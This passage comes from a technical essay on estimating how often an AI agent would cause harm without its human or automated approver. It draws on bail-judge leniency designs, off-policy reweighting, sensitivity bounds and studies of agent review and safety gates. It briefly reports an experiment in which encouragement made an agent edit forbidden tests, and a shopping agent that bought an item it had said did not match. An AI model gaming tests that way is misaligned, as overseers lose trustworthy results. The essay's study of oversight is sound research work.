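The straight line is hard to believe here. Between the middle and lenient approvers, approvals rise by two percentage points and harm by 0.6 points. If the approvers rank proposals alike, 30% of these extra approvals were harmful. If they also block the riskiest proposals first, the 2% of proposals that the lenient approver blocks must be at least as dangerous, so the stand-alone error rate is at least 2.2%. The line also predicts zero harm at an approval rate of about 92% and negative harm below that. The true curve must therefore bend somewhere, and it may bend more sharply above 98%. If 76% of the blocked 2% would cause harm, as with the interventions in the running example, the stand-alone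 error rate would be 3.1%, higher than either curve suggests.

A quadratic can also fit any three points perfectly, so its fit is no evidence that it is right. With 10,000 proposals per approver, chance variation in the number of harms alone gives the quadratic estimate a 95% interval of roughly 1.4% to 3.4%, almost as wide as the worst-case range. A company with three approvers has much less evidence than there was in New York, which had 268 judges, some with adjusted release rates above 90%.

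It is possible to avoid choosing a curve, but only with another strong assumption. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* shows that the data identify the error rate exactly if an approver's leniency affects a proposal's chance of approval by an amount unrelated to its risk. This would be true if the log recorded everything that predicts harm, or if a lenient approver simply added two percentage points to every proposal's chance of approval, safe or dangerous. The error rate would then equal the extra harm divided by the extra approvals. Between the strict and lenient approvers in the example, this gives

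(1.6% − 0.6%) / (98% − 94%) = 25%

The worst-case range ends at 3.6%, so 25% is impossible and the assumption must be false. The formula treats the extra actions that a lenient approver passes as typical of all proposals, but they are borderline cases that a colleague would have stopped.

The paper describes this assumption as often implausible. It also tested methods for training a classifier on 10,459 home loan records, with ten simulated loan officers making the decisions. The method based on ranges predicted better than the one based on the exact formula, even in simulations where the formula was valid. This may be because the formula requires estimating an unstable ratio.

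### When hard cases go to senior staff

All these methods need approvers to receive comparable proposals, but many companies send difficult or expensive actions to senior staff. Suppose a senior approver handles the hard proposals, stops 12% of them and approves another 2% that turn out to be harmful. A junior approver handles routine proposals, stops 1% and approves 0.4% that turn out to be harmful. If we plot harm against approval rate, the straight line through these two points slopes downwards and gives about 0.25% harm at full approval, which is less than either approver has already let through.

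The worst-case ranges reveal the mistake in this case. The senior approver's range is 2% to 14%, and the junior's is 0.4% to 1.4%. These ranges do not overlap, so the two sets of proposals cannot have the same stand-alone error rate. Overlapping ranges would not show that the rates are the same, because moderately different workloads can produce them too.

New York's courts rotate judges through shifts, and Arnold and colleagues compared judges who worked the same shift in the same courtroom, on the same day of the week and in the same month. Within these groups, defendants' recorded characteristics were mostly unrelated to the judge's leniency. A company could similarly assign proposals at random among its senior approvers and, separately, among its junior ones, then estimate a rate for each kind of work. Each group would need at least two approvers of differing strictness, so the comparison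 would be impossible for database changes if one senior employee ruled on all of them.

### Do approvers differ only in strictness?

Approvers rank cases alike if a stricter one blocks everything a more lenient one blocks, and more. The actions that only the lenient approver allows are then a well-defined set of borderline cases. Real approvers may not rank cases alike, since one may worry about payments and another about privacy. *Multi margin selection in leniency designs* explains that two judges who differ in this way can be equally strict overall while treating quite different cases harshly, so no single scale from strict to lenient describes them. In the 1994 paper that set out the ranking condition, the economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist gave judges as an example of where it might fail.

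The New York data also give reason for doubt, because judges there did not simply detain defendants in order of risk. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the second most lenient group of judges could have made all its additional detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third of those additional detainees were among them. Judges might still rank cases alike by some other standard. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that a rule based on predictions of what judges would do performed better than the judges themselves. This suggests that much of the departure from judges' usual pattern was noise rather than private knowledge about the defendant. If approvers are equally erratic, blocked actions may be less dangerous than the approvers' confidence suggests.

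The worst-case ranges do not require approvers to rank cases alike, and neither does extrapolation, strictly speaking. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which judges differ in skill as well as leniency:

misconduct rate among released = μ + ½λ(κ − 1)

Here μ is the rate if everyone were released, κ is the share a judge releases, and λ is the judge's skill at telling risky defendants from safe ones. At κ = 1 the last term disappears, whatever the judge's skill. If average skill is the same at every release rate, the judges' results follow a straight line. If it changes linearly with the release rate, they follow a quadratic. Judges can therefore rank cases differently, as long as the relationship between skill and leniency is simple enough for the chosen curve to fit.

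This assumption can matter as much as the choice of curve. Arnold and colleagues also fitted a fuller model of how judges decide. When they assumed that judges rank cases alike, they estimated white defendants' misconduct risk at 34.6%. When they allowed judges' skill to vary, the estimate rose to 39.1%. That 4.5-point difference is larger than the gap between any two of the three curves' estimates for the same defendants.

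*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* illustrates the danger with three judges who decide whether people were negligent, when 600 of every 1,000 were. The most accurate judge, who also finds people liable most often, does so for 95% of the negligent and 5% of the diligent. The second judge's rates are 70% and 30%, and the third's are 55% and 45%. If these judges were approvers and a finding of liability were a block, they would approve 41%, 46% and 49% of proposals, and 3%, 18% and 27% of all proposals would be both approved and harmful. These points lie exactly on a straight line, which predicts that 180% of proposals would be harmful at full approval, when the true rate is 60%. The error would be smaller for approvers who pass 98% of proposals, because there is much less distance to extrapolate, but a perfect fit still wouldn't show that the prediction was accurate.

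A company can avoid the ranking problem if its approver is a classifier that gives each action a risk score. Copies of the classifier with different cutoffs rank all proposals in the same order and differ only in strictness. If the company assigned proposals to these copies at random, it would know that the ranking condition held, but it would still have no outcomes for actions that scored above the most lenient cutoff.

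### Effects other than the decision

The methods also assume that an approver affects the outcome only by allowing or blocking an action. Arnold and colleagues consider this reasonable for bail judges, who make only one decision in a case, but acknowledge that nobody can test it fully. Judges may also influence defendants in other ways. *Quantifying Deterrence Effects in Judge Designs* (Pitman, 2024) studies how far New York's supervised release programme increases court appearances without detention. If lenient judges also impose more supervision, the defendants they release will behave better than the same people would have with no conditions.

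Approvers have even more ways to affect what follows. An approver may approve a refund and then phone the customer to check the amount, or warn a colleague to keep a backup before approving a deletion. The log records both as unchanged approvals, although the approver may have prevented harm. If lenient approvers do this more often, the curve will be too flat and the estimate for an unsupervised agent too low. Rewrites cause a similar error if the analyst counts them as approvals. In a long task, a refusal can also change what the agent proposes later, so randomly assigning the first proposal doesn't make later proposals comparable across approvers.

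### Actions that every approver blocks

Comparing approvers reveals nothing about an action that none of them would approve. In New York, judges almost always deny bail in cases such as murder, kidnapping and arson. These make up about 0.8% of the cases that Arnold and colleagues studied, so even a completely wrong guess about them could change the overall misconduct rate by no more than 0.8 percentage points. That hardly matters when the rate is around 37%, but for an agent whose stand-alone error rate is between 1.6% and 3.6%, it could determine whether the company removes the approver.

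De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail in this situation, even if the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. They propose using agreement among decision-makers as a substitute for the missing outcomes. When decision-makers consistently reject a certain kind of case, the analyst assumes those cases would have turned out badly and adds them to the data with that label. When decision-makers disagree, some cases of that kind have observed outcomes, and the analyst relies on those.

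Suppose three-quarters of the 2% of proposals that the lenient approver stopped are database deletions, which all three approvers always block. Treating every such deletion as harmful raises the bottom of the range from 1.6% to 3.1% and leaves the top at 3.6%. The narrower range depends entirely on the approvers being right about deletions.

A follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), tested a method of combining observed outcomes with consistent expert decisions. In simulations where outcomes were known only for cases a human had selected, the combined labels gave the best results in every setting except the method's known failure mode. The researchers also varied how far the simulated experts shared a bias against women, because experts can agree and still be wrong.

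An agent's approvers seem especially likely to share errors. They may have had the same training, or they may all follow a company rule that forbids database deletions, in which case their agreement reflects one decision by whoever wrote the rule. Automated approvers may likewise agree because they are built on the same model.

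## Can reweighting the approved actions stand in for the blocked ones?

An approver who stops most large refunds may still let a few through. An analyst can give those few extra weight so that they also represent the large refunds that never ran. This is a simple form of off-policy evaluation, which means using data gathered under an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would perform. Website operators use it to predict how many clicks a new way of choosing advertisements would get, without trying it on real visitors. For an approval log, the old rule is the approver's judgement and the new rule is to run everything.

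### Weights, models and a combination

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes the two usual estimators and a way to combine them. Let x be the recorded features of a proposed action, and e(x) the chance that the approver passes an action with those features unchanged. As before, D = 1 if the approver passed the action and Y = 1 if the action causes harm.

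Inverse probability weighting divides each recorded harm by the chance that the action had of being approved. For n proposals, the estimated stand-alone error rate is

h = (1/n) × Σ D × Y / e(x)

Only approved actions contribute to the sum, because D is 0 for the rest. An approved action that had a 1 in 50 chance of approval counts 50 times.

The alternative is an outcome model. The analyst trains a model on the approved actions to predict the probability of harm, r(x), and averages its predictions over all proposals, approved or not:

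h = (1/n) × Σ r(x)

The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model and uses the weights to correct it:

h = (1/n) × Σ [r(x) + D × (Y − r(x)) / e(x)]

The second term scales up the model's errors on approved actions to represent all proposals. The result is right on average if either r(x) or e(x) is accurate, even if the other is wrong.

Dudík and colleagues explain that outcome models tend to be biased, while weighting tends to give unstable results. Weighting suits website operators because their own software chose the advertisements, so they can usually estimate e(x) well, though rarely perfectly. A human approver does not report the odds of approving a proposal, so the analyst has to estimate e(x) from the share of similar proposals that person approved.

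The features in x also need to be chosen carefully when building an outcome model for an agent. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a shopping agent that wrote that a product did not match the request and then bought it anyway. A model that predicted outcomes from the agent's stated beliefs would have mispredicted this purchase.

### Twenty approvals for a thousand refunds

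Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 large refunds. The approver approves 20, and 3 of those cause harm. The approval rate is 2%, so each approved refund counts 50 times, and the estimated error rate for large refunds is 3 × 50 / 1,000 = 15%.

The 95% interval around this estimate runs from roughly −2% to 32%. The lower limit is an impossible negative rate because the usual formula works badly with so few harms. An exact calculation for three harms in 20 gives 3% to 38%. With either method, the 1,000 rows provide about as much evidence as 20 observations, and one more harmful refund would have raised the estimate to 20%.

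In the same example, the doubly robust estimator can correct an error in either the outcome model or the weights, provided the other is right. Suppose the outcome model learned mainly from small refunds and predicts a 5% chance of harm for every large one. At that rate, there would be one harm among the 20 approved refunds, but there were three. The estimator counts each of the two extra harms 50 times, which adds ten percentage points and brings the estimate to 15%. Now suppose the model correctly predicts 15%, but the analyst counts each approved refund only 30 times. Weighting alone would give 9%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 15%, because the model's errors on the approved refunds cancel out and the wrong weight has no effect.

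All three estimators assume that the approver's choice among large refunds was as good as random. Suppose the approver phoned each customer and approved only the refunds where the story checked out. If 60% of the 980 blocked refunds would have caused harm, the true harm rate is 59%. The estimators would still give 15%, because x contains nothing about the phone calls. The doubly robust estimator needs only one of its two models to be correct, but both use the same log, so both miss the calls.

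This is why the earlier calculation gave 1.16% instead of 4%. It used inverse probability weighting with two groups, flagged and unflagged proposals. Stripe could use the same arithmetic because its software chose at random which suspicious payments to let through.

### Actions with no chance of approval

Weighting also requires overlap, which means that every kind of action being judged must have had some chance of being approved and therefore observed. If an approver blocks every proposal to delete a database, e(x) is 0 for those deletions, so their weight, 1/e(x), is undefined.

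The calculation still produces a number, because only approved actions enter the sum and no deletion was approved. Suppose 150 of 10,000 proposals are deletions, all blocked, and weighting gives a harm rate of 3% for the other 9,850. The formula then estimates 296 harms in 10,000 proposals, or about 3.0%, as if every deletion were harmless. If the analyst weights the harmless actions instead of the harmful ones, the formula estimates that 95.5% of proposals are harmless, which leaves 4.5% harmful, as if every deletion did harm. The two estimates differ by 1.5 percentage points, which is the share of proposals that are deletions.

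Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the error from reweighting equals what the unobserved kinds of action would have contributed, and that more data does not reduce it. They also found that rules learned by plain weighting became much worse when they subtracted one from every reward, so that rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, even though this does not change which action is best.

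An analyst can usually detect this problem from the log. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the average of D / e(x) over all proposals should be 1, and that any shortfall beyond sampling error is an estimate of the share of proposals that had no chance of approval. In the example, the average would be about 0.985. The check needs the true approval chances, which an automated approver could record. If the analyst estimates them with a model that never predicts exactly zero, the shortfall may not appear.

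With a human approver, it is simpler to list the types of action and look for any that the approver never passed. A short run of refusals is weak evidence that the approver always blocks a type of action, because an approver who passes 18% of deletions would still block 15 in a row about one time in 20. The result also depends on how finely the analyst describes the actions. If x includes the full text of each request, every proposal is unique and cannot be compared with any other.

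Sachdeva and colleagues tested several remedies on image-classification and card-fraud data, where they could hide outcomes and later check the results. They wanted to learn good decision rules, not to measure an error rate, but each remedy has an equivalent for approval logs.

| Remedy | Equivalent for the agent | What it assumes or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid unobserved actions | Keep the approver for deletions only | Describes an agent that still has some supervision |
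| Assume the worst outcome | Count all 150 deletions as harmful | Gives an upper limit of 4.5%, not an estimate |
| Predict the missing outcomes | Apply the outcome model to deletions | The model must hold for actions it has never seen run |
| Limit reliance on unobserved actions | Accept only rules that rarely take them | Some error remains, up to the chosen limit |

They prefer the last option, which performed well and did not need an outcome model. A company that wants to remove its approver does not have that choice, because its new rule has to be to run every action. It can still calculate what share of the actions under that rule are unobserved. Here the share is 1.5%, so the deletions can shift the error rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

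The doubly robust estimator automatically fills the gap with predictions. D is always 0 for a deletion, so the correction term vanishes and leaves only r(x), the prediction of a model fitted without any deletion outcomes. The guarantee that one good model is enough holds only where there is overlap. When Sachdeva and colleagues removed some of their outcome model's inputs to make it worse, the doubly robust estimates deteriorated substantially.

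### Borrowing from similar actions

If an approver never passes a certain kind of action, the closest actions that did run may still give some idea of its risk. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, turn this idea into bounds. They assume that the error rate cannot change faster than a chosen limit, L, as the features change:

|r(x₁) − r(x₂)| ≤ L × d(x₁, x₂)

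Here r is the true error rate for each kind of action, and d is the distance between two kinds. Suppose another company's approver approves some refunds of up to 500 dollars and blocks all larger ones. About 10% of refunds near 500 dollars cause harm. If the error rate can change by at most two percentage points for every 100 dollars, the rate is between 2% and 18% for 900-dollar refunds and between 0% and 30% for 1,500-dollar refunds. When error rates are observed at several amounts, the analyst calculates limits from each one and keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

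Khan and colleagues tried this on 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page during one hour in May 2009. Yahoo had chosen the featured articles at random, so the researchers could check their answers. They kept only the visits consistent with a more selective rule that never showed certain articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They then used those visits to evaluate rules that would show those articles more often. Between 4% and 17% of the data points had no overlap. An outcome model used alone overestimated clicks. With L set to 1, the bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than worst-case bounds, and they widened as the model's predictions got worse.

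L is hard to choose. The approved actions can show that a value is too small, but never that it is large enough, because the error rate may change faster among unobserved actions. Detecting that a value is too small can also take many cases. In a test on a standard yeast dataset, samples of 5,000 cases ruled out an L of 2 less than 1% of the time, while samples of 10,000 did so 89% of the time.

Khan and colleagues therefore recommend working back from the decision to the assumption it requires, as with the breakdown level described earlier. If the refund company would accept harm in 15% of 900-dollar refunds, it needs the error rate to rise by no more than 1.25 percentage points per 100 dollars. That is doubtful if, for example, fraudsters ask mainly for large amounts.

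Distance makes sense for refunds, which differ in size, but less sense for most agent actions. Khan and colleagues warn that their bounds become loose when cases have many features, and that outcomes may differ sharply from one category to the next. Editing a record and deleting a database, for example, differ in kind. The method also assumes that the error rates in the observed region are correct, but they will be wrong if the approver passed only the safest 500-dollar refunds.

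### What the approver knew

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that decision-makers know things that are missing from the data, and sometimes don't see everything that is in it. The second point helps the analyst, because a field the approver never looked at cannot have influenced the decision. A log of what was on the approver's screen would make the reweighted estimate easier to judge, though it would miss anything the approver learned elsewhere, such as in a phone call to the customer.

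Hidden differences between patients can badly mislead, as a well-known example from medicine shows. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone therapy after menopause in both an observational study and a randomised trial. Women on the therapy had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease in the observational data, but in the trial the therapy raised the rate of heart disease. The increase was large enough that the researchers stopped the trial early, and prescriptions later fell by 80%.

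Unlike a lack of overlap, this problem can't be detected from a single approver's log. Kallus and Zhou call the assumption that the data contain everything relevant "fundamentally unverifiable", because testing it would require the missing outcomes. If proposals are randomly assigned to approvers and the assumption holds, the approvers' reweighted logs should all produce the same estimate. Comparing these estimates can therefore sometimes show that the assumption is false, but agreement would not show that it is true.

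Kallus and Zhou instead limit how much the unrecorded information could have mattered. Let W = 1 / e(x) be the ordinary weight. If the hidden information changed the odds of approval by at most a factor of Γ, the correct weight lies between

1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1)

For the 20 approved refunds, W is 50. With Γ = 2, the correct weight for each refund is between 25.5 and 99. If the three harmful refunds each count 99 times, they represent 297 of the 1,000 proposals, so the error rate is 29.7%. The error rate falls to 7.7% if they each count 25.5 times. The table repeats this calculation for other values of Γ, leaving out sampling error.

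| Largest effect of unrecorded information on the odds of approval | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (Γ = 1) | 15% | 15% |
| Factor of 2 | 7.7% | 29.7% |
| Factor of 4 | 4.0% | 59.1% |
| Factor of 10 | 1.8% | 90.0% |
| No limit | 0.3% | 98.3% |

In these ranges, the weights of all 20 refunds must also add up to exactly 1,000. Kallus and Zhou's algorithm instead rescales the weights afterwards, which for Γ = 2 would give a wider range, from 4.3% to 40.7%. *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) calls such bounds overly conservative and credits Dorn and Guo (2022) with a sharper version.

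When the outcome is either harm or no harm, this approach is closely related to the limits on the risk ratio discussed earlier. By Bayes' rule, if blocked actions are k times as likely to be harmful as approved ones, a harmful action's odds of approval are the average odds divided by k. In the phone-call example, 60% of the blocked refunds and 15% of the approved ones were harmful, so Γ has to be at least 4. The range for a factor of 4 only just includes the true rate of 59%.

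A company could estimate a plausible Γ by leaving out a recorded feature, such as the refund amount, and seeing how much the estimated odds of approval change. Kallus and Zhou mention this kind of calibration for medical data, but it is less convincing for approvers because their job is to find out whatever makes an action dangerous. In the running example the factor is about 73, and few analysts would choose a limit that high after looking at the effect of any single field. A good approver makes observed and unobserved outcomes differ as much as possible, and *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) warns more generally that the two may differ too much for this model to be useful.

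Kallus and Zhou's second version may fit better if approvers rarely have outside information, because it limits the total change in the weights as well as each individual change. Both versions need overlap, so neither helps with deletions that the approver always blocks. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the same limit on the odds to decisions made over many steps.

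### When chance decides which actions get reviewed

If an experimenter decides at random which actions an approver will see, the approver's private knowledge cannot affect which ones run without review. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on τ-bench Retail, a test in which an agent handles orders and accounts for simulated customers. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, the software either ran it directly or sent it to a reviewer, with equal probability. The reviewer was another AI model, GPT-6 Luna, which could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer a question. It saw the store's policy and the conversation but could not look anything up in the database.

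The agents were GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, two relatively small models. Each attempted 228 tasks ten times, for 2,280 trajectories. The outcome was whether the agent completed the task, not whether each action did harm.

Sawarni and colleagues estimated three effects of review:

- **Reviewing one call while later reviews stay random.** They used the doubly robust estimator with the known probability of one half, so a poor outcome model could make the estimate less precise but not biased.
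- **Reviewing one call with no reviews afterwards.** This requires a model of how the effect of a review depends on the agent's history, because almost no trajectory goes unreviewed from start to finish.
- **Reviewing every call of a given type, compared with never reviewing.** This uses the same kind of model and measures what a company would gain from a selective review policy.

The last comparison uses an agent with no reviewer as its baseline, so it is the most relevant to an agent acting alone. The same calculation can therefore estimate how often the agent would complete its tasks unsupervised, but the researchers report only the gains from review.

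They checked the gains by running nine selective policies with GPT-5 nano, 456 times each. One policy, for example, reviewed every request for order details and nothing else. All nine policies improved on never reviewing, both in the model's estimates and in the direct runs. The 95% intervals overlapped in every case, and the direct estimate fell inside the model's interval for eight of the nine. It is encouraging that a single randomised dataset produced similar estimates to thousands of new runs, but the test is not very precise. With 456 runs, sampling error on a success rate near 50% is about 4.6 percentage points either way, so a moderate error in the model could go unnoticed.

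The benefit of review varied by model and by tool. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing a call improved task success on average, both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. The benefit was clear for the tools that cancel orders and change the items in them, but not for the tool that changes a payment method. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read calls made almost no difference on average, but reviewing requests for a customer's account details did help.

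In a second benchmark, ToolSandbox, agents used 33 tools on a simulated phone. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to time and calculation tools raised its score by 1.8 points, with an interval that included zero. For the tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time, the gain was 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). The researchers examined 49 groups of calls and did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so two or three would be expected to show an effect by chance. They recommend testing such findings in a separate trial.

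The design also works for interventions meant to do harm. Some coding tasks in ImpossibleBench have contradictory tests that the instructions forbid the agent to edit. After failed attempts, the software randomly gave an agent built on Qwen3.5 Flash either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break this rule. Encouragement raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when the agent had one attempt left. The intervals for these two estimates overlap, so the growth in the effect is less certain than the effect itself.

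Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates for the second and third effects depend on the right model of how reviews work, built from features they chose by hand. They also note that stronger agents may have saturated these benchmarks, and that review may help such agents less or in different places. The estimate that avoids the modelling assumption describes the value of one review when about half of the later calls also get reviewed, but most companies don't supervise an agent that way.

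### A small chance of running without review

A company can leave fewer than half of its agent's actions unreviewed, because any known chance above zero gives every kind of action some overlap. If software chooses which actions skip review, nothing the approver knows can influence the choice. Both problems with ordinary approval logs then disappear, at least for judging single actions. Skipping review does cause some additional harm, and the amount depends on where the randomness enters.

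In the running example, the company could let the approver review every action and then have software run a random 5% of the 396 stopped actions as originally proposed. About 20 would run, and about 15 of them would cause harm. The company could then estimate the stand-alone error rate to within roughly 0.75 percentage points of the true 4%. If the software instead chose actions to skip review, about 2,600 of the 10,000 would have to skip it to reach the same precision, and they would cause about 79 harms that the approver would have prevented. Skipping review is less efficient because the approver would have approved most of those actions anyway, but it saves the approver's time.

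Releasing blocked actions does much more harm when nobody can undo them. If the agent proposes 150 deletions of customer databases, releasing 5% of them would destroy seven or eight databases. With a release rate of one in 1,000, there is an 86% chance that no deletions would run, so the company would probably learn nothing while still risking a database. The sensible choice is to leave deletions out of the experiment and accept the 1.5 percentage points of uncertainty they add to the stand-alone error rate.

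## What does the rest of a task show after an approver has stepped in?

After an approver cuts a 900-dollar refund to 90 dollars, the customer replies, and the agent proposes its next action in a situation the approver helped create. The log contains many outcomes after an intervention, but they result from both the approver's and the agent's actions.

### Whose success is a rewritten action?

When an approver rewrites an action, the outcome comes from the approver's version, not the agent's original proposal. The running example has 160 rewritten actions. An analyst can count the agent's original proposals for these in three ways, and each gives a different worst-case range for the agent's stand-alone error rate. The outcomes of the 236 blocked actions are missing in all three.

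| How the analyst counts the 160 original proposals | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| As successes, because the rewritten versions did no harm | 1.00% | 3.36% |
| As errors, because the approver changed them | 2.60% | 4.96% |
| As missing outcomes | 1.00% | 4.96% |

Counting the rewrites as successes gives a range that excludes the true rate of 4%. Counting them as errors gives a range that includes 4%, but only because this approver was usually right. If most of the rewrites had only improved the wording, the true rate could have been below 2.60%. Treating the original proposals as missing avoids both mistakes but gives a wider range.

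The size of an edit is a weak guide to the harm it prevented. Changing $900 to $90 removes one character and saves $810, while making an email friendlier may change every sentence and prevent no harm. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a test of how agents recover from their own mistakes, includes the example of an agent that turned on roaming for the wrong phone line. The tool returned a success message, and the correct action would have differed only in which line it named.

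Much human help never appears as an edit. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports on 588 tasks in which people recalled the most serious difficulty they had met while working with AI agents. Human intervention resolved 76.0% of these difficulties, and the agents recovered by themselves from 23.0%. People mostly supplied context or clarified what they wanted (35.2%), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). They edited part of the work themselves in only 3.2% of cases and took over in 0.7%. Asking about the worst difficulty in each task probably exaggerates how often agents need help, but a log that marks only direct edits would still omit most of the help they got. If an approver blocks a refund with the comment "wrong customer, check the order number", the log will show a block followed by a correct refund that appears to be the agent's own work.

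*CowPilot* (2025) describes a system in which a person and an agent share a web-browsing task, and reports the number of human steps, agent steps and interventions alongside the overall success rate. This is more informative than a success rate alone, but it doesn't show how the task would have ended without the human steps, since one of them may have prevented a failure.

### A safety gate that did the agent's work

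A distillation column separates a mixture of liquids by boiling it, and its operators set purity targets for the products. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed targets for a simulated column every five minutes, and a conventional controller then adjusted the flows. Before each proposal took effect, a safety gate copied the simulation and ran the copy 30 minutes ahead. If the copy broke any of nine safety limits, the gate blocked the proposal and reused the last target it had accepted, which was often the operator's original specification.

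The gate ruled on 1,839 proposals and blocked 590 of them.

| Effect of the block | Blocks | What is missing from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced an off-specification proposal with the specification | 318 | What the agent's proposal would have done |
| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 | Nothing, because the proposed target took effect anyway |
| Ended the run | 51 | The proposal's effect and the rest of the run |

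The 221 blocks that changed nothing occurred because the specified purity, 99%, was also the upper safety limit, and after some disturbances the purity settled very slightly above it. The gate then blocked the agent's proposal of 99% and replaced it with the same value. An analyst who treated every block as an agent's error would count these 221 proposals against the agent, even though it had proposed what the operator wanted.

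Under normal operating conditions, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run of three test scenarios. Only the first proposal, the specification, took effect. After that, the agent had no further effect on the column, so all ten runs of each scenario had identical results.

Rosenthal also ran the agent without the gate, and those runs show that the agent deserves more credit for one result than the other. When the flow into the column fell by 20%, the accumulated deviation from the specification was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it. When the composition of the incoming mixture changed in one direction, the deviation was 0.0038 either way, because the agent kept proposing the specification. A company that saw only the final results with the gate would give the agent equal credit for both. Rosenthal's log keeps the rejected proposals, so a company that read it would learn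 that the agent had proposed something else in the first scenario, but not how much worse the agent would have done without the gate.

Fifty of the 51 run-ending blocks happened at a single operating point, where the first proposal was the specification, which broke the limit. The gate had not yet accepted any target to use instead, so it stopped the run. In ten runs without the gate at that operating point, all with the same disturbance, the agent never abandoned the specification. The blocks were therefore poor evidence that the agent would have failed.

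The gate was more useful at another operating point, where it reduced the median deviation from 6.40 to 0.49. Without the gate, the agent treated the disturbed state of the plant as its new target in six of ten runs, and its proposals drifted away from the specification. The gate still accepted the early drift because each small step looked safe over the next 30 minutes, so the last accepted target had also drifted by the time the gate intervened.

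In a first evaluation, 7 of the 48 blocks at the two operating points with this problem stopped the agent's own attempts to return to the specification. The gate's simulation predicted that returning would break a physical limit, so the attempts might have failed anyway. None of the 47 blocks in a repeat evaluation did this, and Rosenthal treats blocked recoveries as a feature of individual runs. Even so, when a log shows an agent that never returns to the right course, the agent may have been unable to, or the approver may have prevented it.

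The study covers one simulated column and mainly one model. Adding one line to the prompt eliminated the drift in a further ten runs. The proportions of useful, empty and run-ending blocks would differ in another system, but it would be hard to separate the agent's results from the gate's wherever a gate substitutes its own action.

### How one error leads to others

In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents that use professional software, an expert can take over when the agent makes a critical error, repair the damage and let the agent continue from the repaired state. Approvers have a similar effect. Suppose an agent tries to open the wrong customer's account at the third of 20 steps, and the approver redirects it. If the agent's other 19 actions are correct, the log will contain one intervention and 19 good actions. Without the approver, the agent might have made 17 changes to the wrong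 account.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how small early mistakes stay in an agent's working material, such as an intermediate table or a plan. The agent reuses them in later steps as if they were correct, so the final result can be internally consistent but wrong.

Robotics researchers worked out how fast such errors can accumulate. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert from examples of what the expert did. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of the learner's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and no step can cost more than 1, then over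 T steps

extra cost ≤ T² × ε

One factor of T arises because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake may lead to situations the expert never encountered, where the learner may get every remaining step wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this to the learner's inability to get back on track. The table shows the expected number of mistakes when ε is 1%.

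| Length of task | If each mistake stays isolated | If every action after the first mistake is also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 actions | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 actions | 0.4 | 7.2 |

Doubling a task's length doubles the number of isolated mistakes but nearly quadruples the number when one mistake leads to others. Ross and Bagnell's limit is a worst case. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's total loss grows only in proportion to the task length T if the expert could recover from any single mistake within a few steps and the error rate ε is measured in the situations the learner itself gets into.

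An approver's log is similar to the expert's examples because it shows the agent mostly in situations that the approver has kept free of errors. The comparison is loose, since agents do not simply copy their approvers and approvers miss some errors. But in both cases, the record leaves out how the agent behaves when its own mistakes go uncorrected, so the log's error rate does not measure this.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how earlier errors affect a language model's later accuracy. The models kept a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfect. An approver who corrects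 an agent's mistakes may therefore also be lowering its later error rate.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current agents also reason first, so one mistake may be less likely to lead to others. But reasoning doesn't remove the original mistake. If a model adds the right number to a wrong total, the new total is still wrong, though Sinha and colleagues' measure of accuracy per turn would count the addition as correct.

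### From actions to whole tasks

Companies usually care whether a task went well, so they need to convert a rate per action into a rate per task. Suppose each task in the running example has 20 actions, so the 10,000 proposals come from 500 tasks. Suppose also that every action has the same probability p of causing harm, independently of the others, and that one harmful action spoils the task. The share of spoiled tasks is then

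1 − (1 − p)²⁰

| Stand-alone error rate per action | Share of tasks spoiled |
|---|---|
| 1.00% (lowest possible) | 18% |
| 4.00% (true rate) | 56% |
| 4.96% (highest possible) | 64% |

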